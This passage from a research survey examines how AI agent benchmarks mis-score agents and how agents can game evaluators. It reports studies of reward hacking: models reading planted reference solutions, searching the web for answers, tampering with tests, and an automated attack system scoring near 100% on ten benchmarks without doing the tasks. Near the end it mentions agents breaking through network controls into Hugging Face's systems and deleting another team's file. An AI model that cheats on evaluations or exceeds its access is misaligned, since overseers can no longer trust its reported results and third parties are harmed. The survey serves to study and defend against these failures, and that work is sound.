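On 30 file tasks, the programs agreed with MCPMark's evaluators on all 141 example states. On 122 states that agents later produced, the programs agreed with the evaluators on 113, passed three that the evaluators rejected, and failed six that they accepted. The examples overstated how well the programs would match the evaluators on agents' work, because agents made mistakes and found solutions that the model had not anticipated.

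The programs were still good enough to improve an agent. Li and colleagues used their scores to search for better instructions for GLM-5.2, and the number of tasks it solved rose from 6 to 18 of 30, as scored by MCPMark. To correct the three false passes, they compared each accepted state with one that a stronger agent had produced for the same task. The differences showed which conditions were missing from the programs, and the revised programs rejected all three.

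The experiment does not compare these programs with evaluators that lack access to the state. It also requires an existing trusted evaluator, because it used MCPMark's verdicts to determine which programs were accurate enough to use and which of their passes were false. On a new task without such an evaluator, a designer would need another way to find the programs' mistakes.

### Who holds the tools

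Barres and colleagues changed who holds the tools in τ²-bench's telecom tasks and kept the final checks the same. In the *no-user* condition, the agent controls every tool, including those for the customer's phone, and works alone from a ticket that describes the problem and the criteria for success.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the normal condition, 18 percentage points less than in the no-user condition. For o4-mini, the difference was 25 points. In another condition, the agent was given every call needed to solve the task but still had to get the customer to make some of them. Both models also solved more tasks in this condition than in the normal one, and o4-mini improved more than GPT-4.1. Finding the solution and guiding the customer through it were therefore separate difficulties.

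The drop of about 20 points is only partly due to moving tools. An agent working alone also doesn't have to ask what is wrong, is given the criteria for success in writing, and isn't affected by the simulated customer's mistakes. It still doesn't have the evaluation-only tools.

Both models date from April 2025, and newer ones do much better when the customer holds the phone. Advani collected 4,050 telecom runs from the leaderboard, from models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 3,608 of them (89%) passed. Giving these models control of the phone could add at most 11 points on average, so the 20-point gap doesn't apply to them.

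Hsu and Lu (2026) studied a similar question with newer models in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*. They took 18 shop tasks from τ-bench and gave the company's 15 tools to different parties. In every condition, the agent could ask the customer for information, and the evaluator compared the final database with the expected one. Four OpenAI models attempted each task three times in each condition.

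| Who holds the company's tools | Average success |
|---|---|
| The agent | 83% |
| One simulated colleague, whose abilities the agent knows | 74% |
| Six simulated colleagues, whose abilities the agent has to discover | 45% |

GPT-5.2 dropped 63 points when it went from one colleague to six, and GPT-5.4 dropped 30. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol each dropped 11 points. With so few tasks, those 11-point drops could be due to chance, as could the smaller differences between having the tools directly and working through one colleague.

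When the agent had six colleagues, 118 of the 216 runs failed, and in 94 of these the agent never tried to change anything. Most often, it had contacted the colleague who could look up a fact it needed, but never got the answer. We can't tell from the data whether the agent asked badly or the colleague, also a language model, answered badly. The colleagues were also less helpful than real ones, because they never referred the agent to someone else. Hsu and Lu acknowledge that the condition changes several things at once, including the number of participants and how specialised they are, so we can't attribute the loss to how the tools were divided alone.

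Redistributing information can also break a task by accident. After the first batch of runs, Hsu and Lu found that the information given to the simulated customer in eight of the 18 tasks did not match the original. The evaluator still expected the original result, so an agent could have failed because the customer could not provide a fact the agent needed. Hsu and Lu corrected these tasks and repeated 384 runs.

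The allocation also affected how well the benchmark distinguished the models. When the agent held the tools, the best and worst models were 9 points apart, and none of the differences between models was statistically clear. With six colleagues, the gap was 52 points, and five of the six pairs of models differed clearly. Hsu and Lu noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and when they randomly split the tasks in half, the models did not reliably rank in the same order in both halves.

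## Audits of published benchmarks: where the evaluator's view and the agent's tools come apart

When Hsu and Lu redistributed the tools and information in τ-bench, they accidentally left some simulated customers without facts that the agent needed. Published benchmarks contain similar *divergences*, which are mismatches between what the evaluator checks and the instructions, observations and tools that the agent had. Auditors have documented four kinds. The table gives examples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks; τ-bench's airline tasks; and MedAgentBench, a simulation of electronic health records.

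| Divergence | Example | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator requires something that the agent was never told | A hidden test in SWE-bench Verified needs a function name that the task never mentions | Fails correct work |
| The evaluator accepts a state that breaks the stated rules | A τ-bench answer key cancels a flight that the policy forbids cancelling | Passes the violation, fails compliance |
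| Doing nothing produces the expected state | In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse the request | Passes an agent that did no work |
| A tool reports an effect it did not have | MedAgentBench confirms an order that it never writes to the record | Passes a run that changed nothing |

### Requirements that the agent never received

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a problem report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the developers fixed the problem. The agent changes the code, and the evaluator runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some tests check that old features still work. The others come from the developers' fix, so they check for one solution to a problem that may have several.

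OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- *Narrow tests* (35.5%) require implementation details that the task leaves open. One task asks for a diagram program to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
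- *Wide tests* (18.8%) check features that the task does not mention. One task describes a single missing result in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. Faults are probably less common among the tasks it did not audit, because it targeted tasks that models often failed. Still, three experts had reviewed every task to remove such faults before the benchmark's release.

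A model can meet a hidden requirement if it saw the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Success on such a task may reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

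OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The auditors had to distinguish missing requirements from ordinary ambiguity, which an engineer can often resolve by studying the surrounding code. OpenAI therefore used investigating agents that could read the project and run its tests. A researcher made the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could not find faults in the rest.

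Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak to catch an incomplete solution, rather than too strict. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

### Answer keys that break the rules

An answer key can also require something that the agent's instructions forbid. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard page, keeps only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. It leaves out tasks with various faults, including those whose answer keys contradict the airline's policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy forbids cancelling. An agent can pass one of these contradictory tasks only by breaking the policy in the way the key expects. Better access to the database would not help, because the evaluator correctly compares the agent's database with the expected one, but the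 expected one is wrong.

When an answer key contradicts the policy document, either could be wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) treats the answer keys as the company's real requirements and the policy document as flawed, and uses the mismatches to test whether agents can update their understanding of a policy. Which one is wrong makes little difference to an ordinary benchmark score, because the agent receives only the policy.

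In other tasks, the policy has no single correct reading. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the airline and shop policies in τ²-bench. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows customers with these tickets to upgrade their cabin. It does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents allow this and others refuse, but the evaluator accepts only one of these outcomes.

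Gaps like this affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 together passed 37% of their runs on these tasks and 51% on the others. The difference was largest for GPT-5, which passed 32% on the affected tasks and 64.5% on the others. Part of the difference comes from how Cao selected the tasks, because a task counted as affected only if at least one run had failed. The figures for single models are also rough, because each model attempted each of the seven tasks only four times.

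The shop's policy has gaps too, but its tools resolve them. For example, the policy doesn't say whether a customer can cancel an order after changing its items. The tool rejects the cancellation, so agents that read the policy differently end up with the same result. The airline's tools enforce fewer rules. They don't check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, as the airline's policy warns the agent. This weakness comes from τ-bench's deliberate choice to leave some rules to the agent.

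τ³-bench, the next version, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. But its designers changed the customers' instructions and the answer keys, not the policy. On the upgrade question, one task now expects the agent to allow the workaround and another expects a refusal. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both, as well as any future task that raises the question.

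### Tasks that an idle agent passes

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of requirements for tasks, evaluators and reporting, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks where success did not reliably depend on the intended ability, seven had evaluators whose passes did not reliably mean success, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

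One audit's best-known example is an agent that returns only empty responses. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so the empty agent passes. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35%.

These tasks still detect an agent that gives in to the customer, because it makes a forbidden change to the database and fails. Agents made such changes in Im's experiments. But the evaluator can't distinguish a justified refusal from a crash, or from an agent that never looked up the ticket. It also rewards an agent for refusing too often.

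The problem persisted in τ²-bench. *Veritas* reports 24 airline tasks whose gold solution makes no change to the database. One of them also requires the agent's messages to include certain information, but an agent that does nothing earns full marks on the other 23.

WebArena had a similar fault. Some of its tasks cannot be completed, and the judge model accepted an empty reply to them. The corrected version requires the agent to report why the task cannot be done, using one of the statuses listed in ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, such as "not found" or "permission denied". For τ-bench, an equivalent fix would check that the agent looked up the reservation and gave the customer the right reason.

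An evaluator can wrongly pass an agent that takes a trivial action, just as it can one that does nothing. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. To detect this attack, the evaluator searched the database's log, which the agent could not access, for the command `SLEEP`. But the log can contain the command even if the database never executes it. An agent could therefore pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

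### A contract for every tool

Evaluators that read the state usually assume that the tools work as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested this assumption in four benchmarks. Their method has three steps:

1. *Write a contract.* For each tool, an author turns its advertised behaviour into conditions that a program can check. These cover what must be true before a call, what the call changes, what it leaves alone, and which arguments matter. Where a condition comes from published text, such as the tool's description, the contract quotes that text.
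2. *Test the tool.* The checker starts a fresh environment, takes a snapshot, calls the tool and takes another snapshot. It makes calls that should work and calls that the tool should refuse, and it varies one argument at a time.
3. *Trace the defect.* Another program finds the tasks whose evaluators read data that the defect affects.

MedAgentBench did not fit the checker, so the auditors compared its code with its descriptions by hand. They sorted defects into six classes.

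| Class | Rule | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the advertised change is missing | MedAgentBench's write requests; `update_scheduled_transaction` in AgentDojo |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool accepts a call that it should refuse | `refuel_data` in τ²-bench |
| Ignored argument | Changing an argument that should matter makes no difference to the state | `update_scheduled_transaction`, `reserve_car_rental` and `invite_user_to_slack` in AgentDojo; `venmo_social` in MM-ToolSandbox |
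| Partial effect | Some advertised changes happen and others don't | `cancel_reservation` in τ²-bench |
| Invariant break | Permitted calls lead to a state that should be impossible | Nowhere |
| Reset leak | Resetting the environment does not restore the starting state | Nowhere |

The main audit covered 34 tools that change the state or are supposed to: 19 in τ²-bench, seven in AgentDojo, five in MM-ToolSandbox and three in MedAgentBench. It confirmed seven defects in the tools and one in MedAgentBench's evaluator.

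AgentDojo tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Its banking tool `update_scheduled_transaction` can make a payment recurring but cannot make it stop recurring, and it returns the same confirmation either way. The `reserve_car_rental` tool leaves the end time out of the stored reservation but includes it in the confirmation. No task uses `reserve_car_rental`, so this defect does not affect current scores.

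The auditors later tested AgentDojo's other 18 state-changing tools and found two more defective ones, for a total of at least five out of 25. One of these, `cancel_calendar_event`, is described as removing the event from the calendar, but it only marks the event as cancelled, and both tools for viewing events still return it. An agent that checked the calendar could conclude that the cancellation had failed.

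### When a simplification is harmless

Every simulated environment leaves things out, so the auditors needed a rule for telling defects from reasonable shortcuts. They treated a simplification as harmless if the agent could read about it, and as a defect otherwise. Notes in the benchmark's paper, code comments and log lines do not count, because the agent never sees them. A benchmark measures the agent's behaviour, and the agent can act only on what it has been given.

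Designers can therefore fix a defect by changing either the tool or its description. If `cancel_calendar_event` were described only as marking an event as cancelled, the existing code would be correct.

The rule identifies misleading interfaces, which don't always produce wrong scores. For example, `reserve_car_rental` breaks the rule without affecting any task. Disclosure may also be a poor fix when it makes the simulation less realistic, because a hospital agent that knows its orders are not carried out may behave differently from one that believes they are real.

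The rule also depends on how someone reads the tool's description. In τ²-bench, `suspend_line` requires a reason, which it logs but does not store in the database. Bellibatlu and colleagues left this case undecided because it is unclear from the description whether the tool is supposed to store the reason.

### An order that nobody recorded

MedAgentBench has 300 cases, half of which ask the agent to find information and half to take an action, such as ordering a test. The agent reads records with GET requests, which reach the simulated record system. It submits orders with POST requests, which the harness checks for valid format and answers with "POST request accepted and executed successfully", without sending them to the record system or adding the order to the patient's record.

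The benchmark's paper explains this design, but the agent's instructions and tool descriptions don't. An agent that looked up the record to confirm its order would find nothing and might reasonably submit the order again.

The evaluator searches the transcript for the success message, then checks the contents of the request that came before it. In 60 of the 150 action cases, it uses only the transcript. In the other 90, it also reads some live records, but it still checks the order in the transcript rather than in the record system, where the order would not appear.

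The MedAgentBench paper reports action success rates from 0% to 71.33% for 12 models. These rates indicate whether a model can compose the right order, which is a large part of the task, but they don't measure whether a patient's record changed or whether the agent could handle an order that failed to go through.

### Data for a suspended phone line

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the evaluator reads the state, but a defective tool can still lead to a wrong result. The agent uses `refuel_data` to add mobile data to a customer's line and bill for it. The tool's description says that the line must be active, but the code that checks this is commented out. When the checker requested 40 GB for a suspended line, the tool added the data, created a bill for $80 and reported success.

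The gold solutions of 1,120 of the 2,285 telecom tasks use this tool. Bellibatlu and colleagues added calls to each of these solutions that suspend the line just before the refuel and resume it just after. They ran every modified sequence with the published tool and again with a repaired tool that enforces the check.

| Version of `refuel_data` | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The tool adds data to the suspended line, which then becomes active again | Pass on all 1,120 |
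| Repaired | The tool refuses, and the line becomes active again without the extra data | Fail on all 1,120 |

The evaluator passes the run with the defective tool and fails the run with the repaired one. Both verdicts are accurate about the final state, because only the first customer ends up with the data. The second run arguably deserves to fail. The first is the problem, because the agent broke a stated rule and left nothing in the final state that the assertion functions could detect. When the auditors left the line suspended at the end, the two versions of the tool led to different verdicts on only 312 tasks. On the other 808, the suspended line made other assertions fail with both versions.

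The second τ²-bench defect shows that comparing whole databases can also hide a faulty tool. When the agent cancels an airline reservation, `cancel_reservation` does not make the seats available again. The agent cannot see the log, which contains the line "Seats release not implemented!!!" The gold solution used to produce the expected database calls the same tool. If the agent cancels the right reservation, the same seats are missing from both databases, so the databases match.

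### Limits of the contract audit

The gold solutions trigger neither τ²-bench defect. They call `refuel_data` only on active lines and never cancel a reservation made during the same task. The 1,120 altered sequences prove that the evaluator can reward the defect, but there are 1,120 only because the auditors constructed one per task. They had no recorded agent runs to test. An agent might trigger the defect by adding data before it notices that a line is suspended, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

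The auditors also inserted 51 artificial defects into real tools, and the checker detected 11, so a tool that passes the checker may still be faulty. For 29 of the 33 defects it clearly missed, the contract covered the defect but no test call exposed it. Some of these defects may have had no effect.

False alarms were less common. All 25 of the checker's flags on deliberately altered tools were correct, but it flagged two of five harmless calls designed to look suspicious. In one, the auditors asked a tool to set a reservation's number of bags to its existing value, and the checker wrongly reported that the tool had ignored the argument because the record did not change.

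Reading the code uncovered more defects than running the checker. People found seven of the eight defects in the main audit that way, and a simple scan of the code found the other. The checker then confirmed the defects it could test. The only new defect it found was in `cancel_calendar_event`, one of a set of 12 tools that the auditors had chosen in advance. They had chosen τ²-bench and MedAgentBench because they already knew of defects there, so the audit doesn't show how common such defects are across benchmarks.

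### Repairing WebArena

Older web benchmarks show how much a mismatch between the evaluator's view and the agent's tools can affect scores, and how fixing one mismatch can create another. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failed runs on a 165-task subset of WebArena. They tested four set-ups, varying the step limit and whether the agent received a written guide to the websites. In each set-up, they found 9 to 14 runs that had satisfied the request but failed the automatic evaluation. Counting these runs as successes raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Common causes were answers in an unexpected format and correct changes that the final rule missed.

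The errors also hid a possible difference between set-ups. With a limit of 15 steps, the agent passed 49 tasks both with and without the guide before the review. After the review, it passed 61 with the guide and 58 without, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only runs that the evaluator had marked as failures, so their corrections could only raise scores. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of 150 failed runs from five benchmarks, acknowledges the same limitation. OpenAI's first audit also started from tasks that models often failed. This partly explains why these audits mostly found evaluators too strict, while *Veritas*, which tested evaluators with deliberately wrong solutions, mostly found them too lenient.

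*WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 original tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced loose text matching with comparisons designed for dates, prices and other data types. False failures fell by about 11% for the one agent tested. The new evaluator can also be stricter. According to ServiceNow, the old one could pass an agent that opened the page with the requested data but never reported the data, and the new one fails it.

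For many tasks, the new evaluator reads a record of the traffic between the browser and the website, so testers can rescore a run later without restarting the websites, and changes to the page layout no longer break the check. But an agent can complete a task without using the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that sends requests directly to a website's programming interface. Baya can create the requested forum post, but the evaluator does not detect it because the browser never sent the request that the evaluator checks for. For such tasks, Baya's developers kept the clarified instructions but went back to WebArena's original checks of the resulting page.

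WebArena's traffic record, like the evidence MedAgentBench uses, shows a request and a reply. WebArena's is more trustworthy because a working website handles the request, but it still records what the agent sent, not what the site stored.

### Tests for a benchmark before release

Designers can find many divergences by running a benchmark with solutions whose correctness they already know. The table shows how five checks apply to the four kinds of divergence. The entries follow from how each check works, and the cases above illustrate most of them.

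| Check | Tool reports a false effect | Requirement the agent never received | Rule-breaking state accepted | Doing nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the gold solution with the agent's tools | Only if the evaluator checks the state independently | No | Only if the tools enforce the rule | No |
| Run a do-nothing agent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Score wrong solutions | Rarely | No | Yes, if one of them breaks the rule | Yes, if one of them does nothing |
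| Score correct solutions that differ from the gold one | No | Yes | Yes, if the gold solution breaks the rule | No |
| Check tools against their descriptions | Yes | No | Only if a tool should have refused the call | No |

Replaying the reference solution, as τ²-bench does for its telecom tasks, catches missing tools and broken environments. When the *Veritas* team ran the reference solutions of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, half failed or produced no verdict in the team's environment. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes replays under tighter security rules, which can make a previously fair task impossible. If the reference solution no longer works, the auditors try to write another that obeys the rules. But in SWE-bench Verified, the developers' own fix passes every narrow test, so a replay does not reveal requirements that only the developers knew about.

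A do-nothing agent takes very little effort to run. It would have exposed τ-bench's impossible tasks before release, and its score gives readers a baseline for judging real agents. But it catches only some evaluator errors. *Veritas* covers 72 terminal-based tasks with working reference solutions. The evaluators for all 72 rejected the do-nothing run, but nine of them accepted other wrong results.

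*Veritas* tested the τ²-bench evaluator with wrong solutions, made by removing one step from the gold solution or slightly changing one argument, and with harmless variants, such as adding a call that only reads a record. Of 146 airline and banking tasks, 89 passed every test. On the 33 tasks where the evaluator rejected an idle agent but accepted some wrong solution, it caught an average of only 53% of the wrong solutions. It rejected no harmless variants, but an extra lookup is a mild test that would not reveal a policy with two defensible readings.

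The same approach found faults in carefully built evaluators. DeepSWE is a programming benchmark whose designers wrote the checks by hand to accept any working solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, its evaluator gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes missing. In Agents' Last Exam, one evaluator compared only totals, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

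When a benchmark's tests are checked with deliberately broken solutions, someone still has to confirm that those solutions are wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the team shortened the reference solutions or corrupted their output, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered solutions. A manual review found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task, so only the other ten revealed faults in the tests.

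The best way to check for hidden requirements is to get a correct solution from someone who has seen only what the agent sees. ToolSandbox did something close to this by having a second expert play the agent. Where such solutions are too expensive, reviewers can compare each of the evaluator's conditions with the instructions and ask how the agent could have learned of it. OpenAI's reviewers started from the visible task, the tests and the reference solution, and looked at the models' attempts only after forming their own judgement.

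Checking tools against their descriptions takes the most skilled work for each defect found, and it misses too many defects to certify a tool as sound. It makes most sense where a tool's own message counts as evidence, as in MedAgentBench, though a simpler repair there is to store the order and have the evaluator read it back.

Repairing an evaluator can make old and new scores hard to compare. *Permission Denied* describes one way to limit this problem. If an agent reached the goal but failed an overly specific assertion, the auditors may change the assertion only to make it accept more solutions. They then apply the repaired evaluator to every condition in the experiment and keep the original verdicts so that others can see which results changed.

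## Attack studies: what happens when the agent can reach the evaluator's side

A list of permitted tools is enough to keep τ-bench's agent away from the evaluator, but not an agent with a shell, which can run any command on a computer. If the code for τ²-bench's assertion functions were on that computer, the agent could not call `assert_service_status` as a tool, but it could open the function's file, learn what the function checks, and perhaps change it so that it always passes.

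The agent's code can also interfere with grading after the agent has stopped. To grade a programming task, the evaluator usually has to run the agent's program, often on the same machine as the tests. While running, the program may be able to read or alter the test files or the report of the results.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes early cases of models exploiting bugs in its scoring code or altering the task's set-up. When asked, the same models rejected such strategies, so they apparently understood that the user would not want them.

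Trashchenkov (2026) argues in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that instructing an agent to leave the evaluator alone is no safeguard, because nothing forces the agent to obey, and that isolation has to be "structural rather than instructional". The benchmark removes the answer key and the evaluator's code from each task before the agent receives it. The agent then works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no path to the benchmark's code.

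### Six kinds of weakness

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, sort the known attacks on programming benchmarks into six classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agent obtains expected answers or hidden tests | A model retrieved the answer that the scoring program had already calculated |
| Forged observations | The evaluator believes a success report that the agent's code could have written | A submitted patch can change the results that the test program reports |
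| Tampering | The agent changes the tests, the scoring code or the tools they use | An agent disabled a failing check in the code it was asked to fix |
| Interference between tests | Something left over from one test changes the result of another | One half of a two-language program can replace the other half before its turn |
| Malicious evidence | The agent's output breaks the component that reads it | A reported number could be large enough to exhaust the grader's memory |
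| Misuse of access | The agent uses a permitted connection for something the task does not need | Agents searched the internet for published answers |

An agent can exploit the first weakness without changing anything. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the developers' fixes in the project's history, which the benchmark had left on the agent's machine.

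### An automated attack on ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) to attack a benchmark in three stages:

1. *Reconnaissance.* BenchJack reads the benchmark's code and works out how it runs tasks, where it keeps the answers, and where the agent's output reaches the evaluator.
2. *Flaw scan.* It looks for eight known types of flaw, such as an evaluator that shares the agent's environment, and lists the tasks that each one affects.
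3. *Attack.* It writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, runs it, and improves it.

The attack has to start the benchmark in the official way, with a standard agent, and use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run. But BenchJack designs the attack after reading all the benchmark's code, so a high score shows that an attack exists, not that an agent would find it on its own.

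BenchJack found working attacks on all ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues selected, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. On nine of them, it scored close to 100% without solving any tasks. AgentBench's tasks are too varied for one attack, but BenchJack still passed every task in one of its database sections.

The audit found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The successful attacks relied mainly on two general flaws: the evaluator shared an environment with the agent, or it trusted output that the agent's code could have changed. A designer could therefore fix dozens of individual tasks and still have a benchmark that one attack defeats completely.

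Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the benchmarks' basic design. If the agent's code and the evaluator run in the same place, patching one route between them leaves others open.

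The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attacking and patching, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on none of the tasks in WebArena and OSWorld. A different attacker might still find attacks that BenchJack missed.

The paper turns these findings into a checklist of 30 questions for designers. Six of them concern isolation, and amount to the following advice:

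- Run the evaluator outside the agent's container (a closed-off environment for running programs) or virtual machine.
- Keep answers and grading criteria off the agent's file system.
- Make tests and scoring scripts read-only.
- Copy the agent's work elsewhere before inspecting it.
- Confirm that nobody has altered the scoring scripts before running them.
- If the agent and the evaluator have to share an environment, separate them with the operating system's permissions.

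Hiding the evaluator's code makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five collections of terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands. Three models were told to find shortcuts but could not see the evaluator's code. On 409 tasks (22%), at least one of them cheated successfully. A judge model decided which passing runs were cheating, and a manual check of the first 49 affected tasks found no false alarms.

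According to Houlamy and colleagues, the same project also moved the evaluator into a separate, clean container and repeatedly strengthened it. The strongest attacker that could read the evaluator's code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on the project's Terminal-Bench tasks. The agent's program still ran where the evaluator computed the verdict.

### How often agents cheat without being told to

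*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured what agents do when they have the opportunity to cheat, whereas the attackers above were trying to cheat. In each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, the agent's machine had an `admin` folder containing the reference solution and the tests. A monitoring program recorded every time the agent opened or changed these files, so the study did not need a judge to decide what had happened.

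They ran five models on every task under five conditions, which differed only in an extra instruction. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Extra instruction | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-sol | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 30.7 | 34.5 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| There may be a vulnerability; avoid it | 11.8 | 17.4 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
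| There may be an information leak; do not exploit it | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Do not read the `admin` folder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

Instructions helped most when they described the leak. The second row is the most realistic, because a designer who knew about a leak would normally remove it. Even the most specific rule did not always work. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the rule against reading the files might still allow running them.

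Whether the first row measures cheating is debatable. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for and contains no prohibition. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found the reference solution in the tests and offered to redo the task without it. That was honest, but if such a run passes, the score still overstates what the agent can do by itself.

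The rates are a lower bound on cheating in these tasks, because the monitor covers only the planted files. But they don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks, where the answers may not be in a folder. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other tests. On ImpossibleBench, where the unit tests contradict the task description and a model can pass them only by cheating, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four with the planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench, so a model's rate on one test is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

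*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study at the security company Dreadnode, found high rates of cheating without planting anything. It gave 22 models 23 puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. Each model attempted each puzzle once without a rule against cheating, once with a short rule and once with a severe warning, for a total of 1,518 runs. A judge model and a program that searched for suspicious commands checked every run, and people settled the unclear cases.

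| Instruction | Passes | Passes that involved cheating | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 |
| Short rule | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 |
| Severe warning | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 |

The middle row omits one model whose runs failed for technical reasons. Without a rule, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, but only two without cheating. The rules may even have helped agents solve more puzzles properly, since those that would have looked up the answer had to try to solve the puzzle themselves.

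Most of this cheating relied on the web rather than the evaluator's files. Of the 167 runs with cheating in the first condition, 161 involved searching the web for published solutions with search tools that the researchers had provided, and 15 involved looking for the answer in the agent's own environment. With the severe warning, web searches fell to 25 runs, but searches of the environment rose slightly, to 20. Keeping the evaluator on a separate machine would have stopped few of these agents, because the answers were on the internet.

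NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier checked Cybench runs and found only four in which an agent solved the task with an answer from the internet. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their wider definition, which includes failed attempts, and partly to their including a condition with no rule.

Definitions matter even more for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker gives 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model.

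Gray Swan's definition includes crossing boundaries unrelated to scoring. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. The results are useful for comparing models because all of them faced the same scenarios, but they don't measure how often an agent would attack an evaluator.

Cheating can also involve systems outside the benchmark. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for material related to their tasks.

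### Where existing frameworks put the evaluator

Many benchmarks run on a shared framework, whose design determines which parts of the evaluation the agent's code can reach.

The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, describes the scorer as a separate function that receives the state of the run and the expected answer, while the agent's shell commands run in a container. In its example of a cybersecurity puzzle, the scorer only checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag, so it does not need to rely on anything in the container. But Houlamy and colleagues point out that when a scorer has to run the agent's program, it typically does so in the container where the agent worked.

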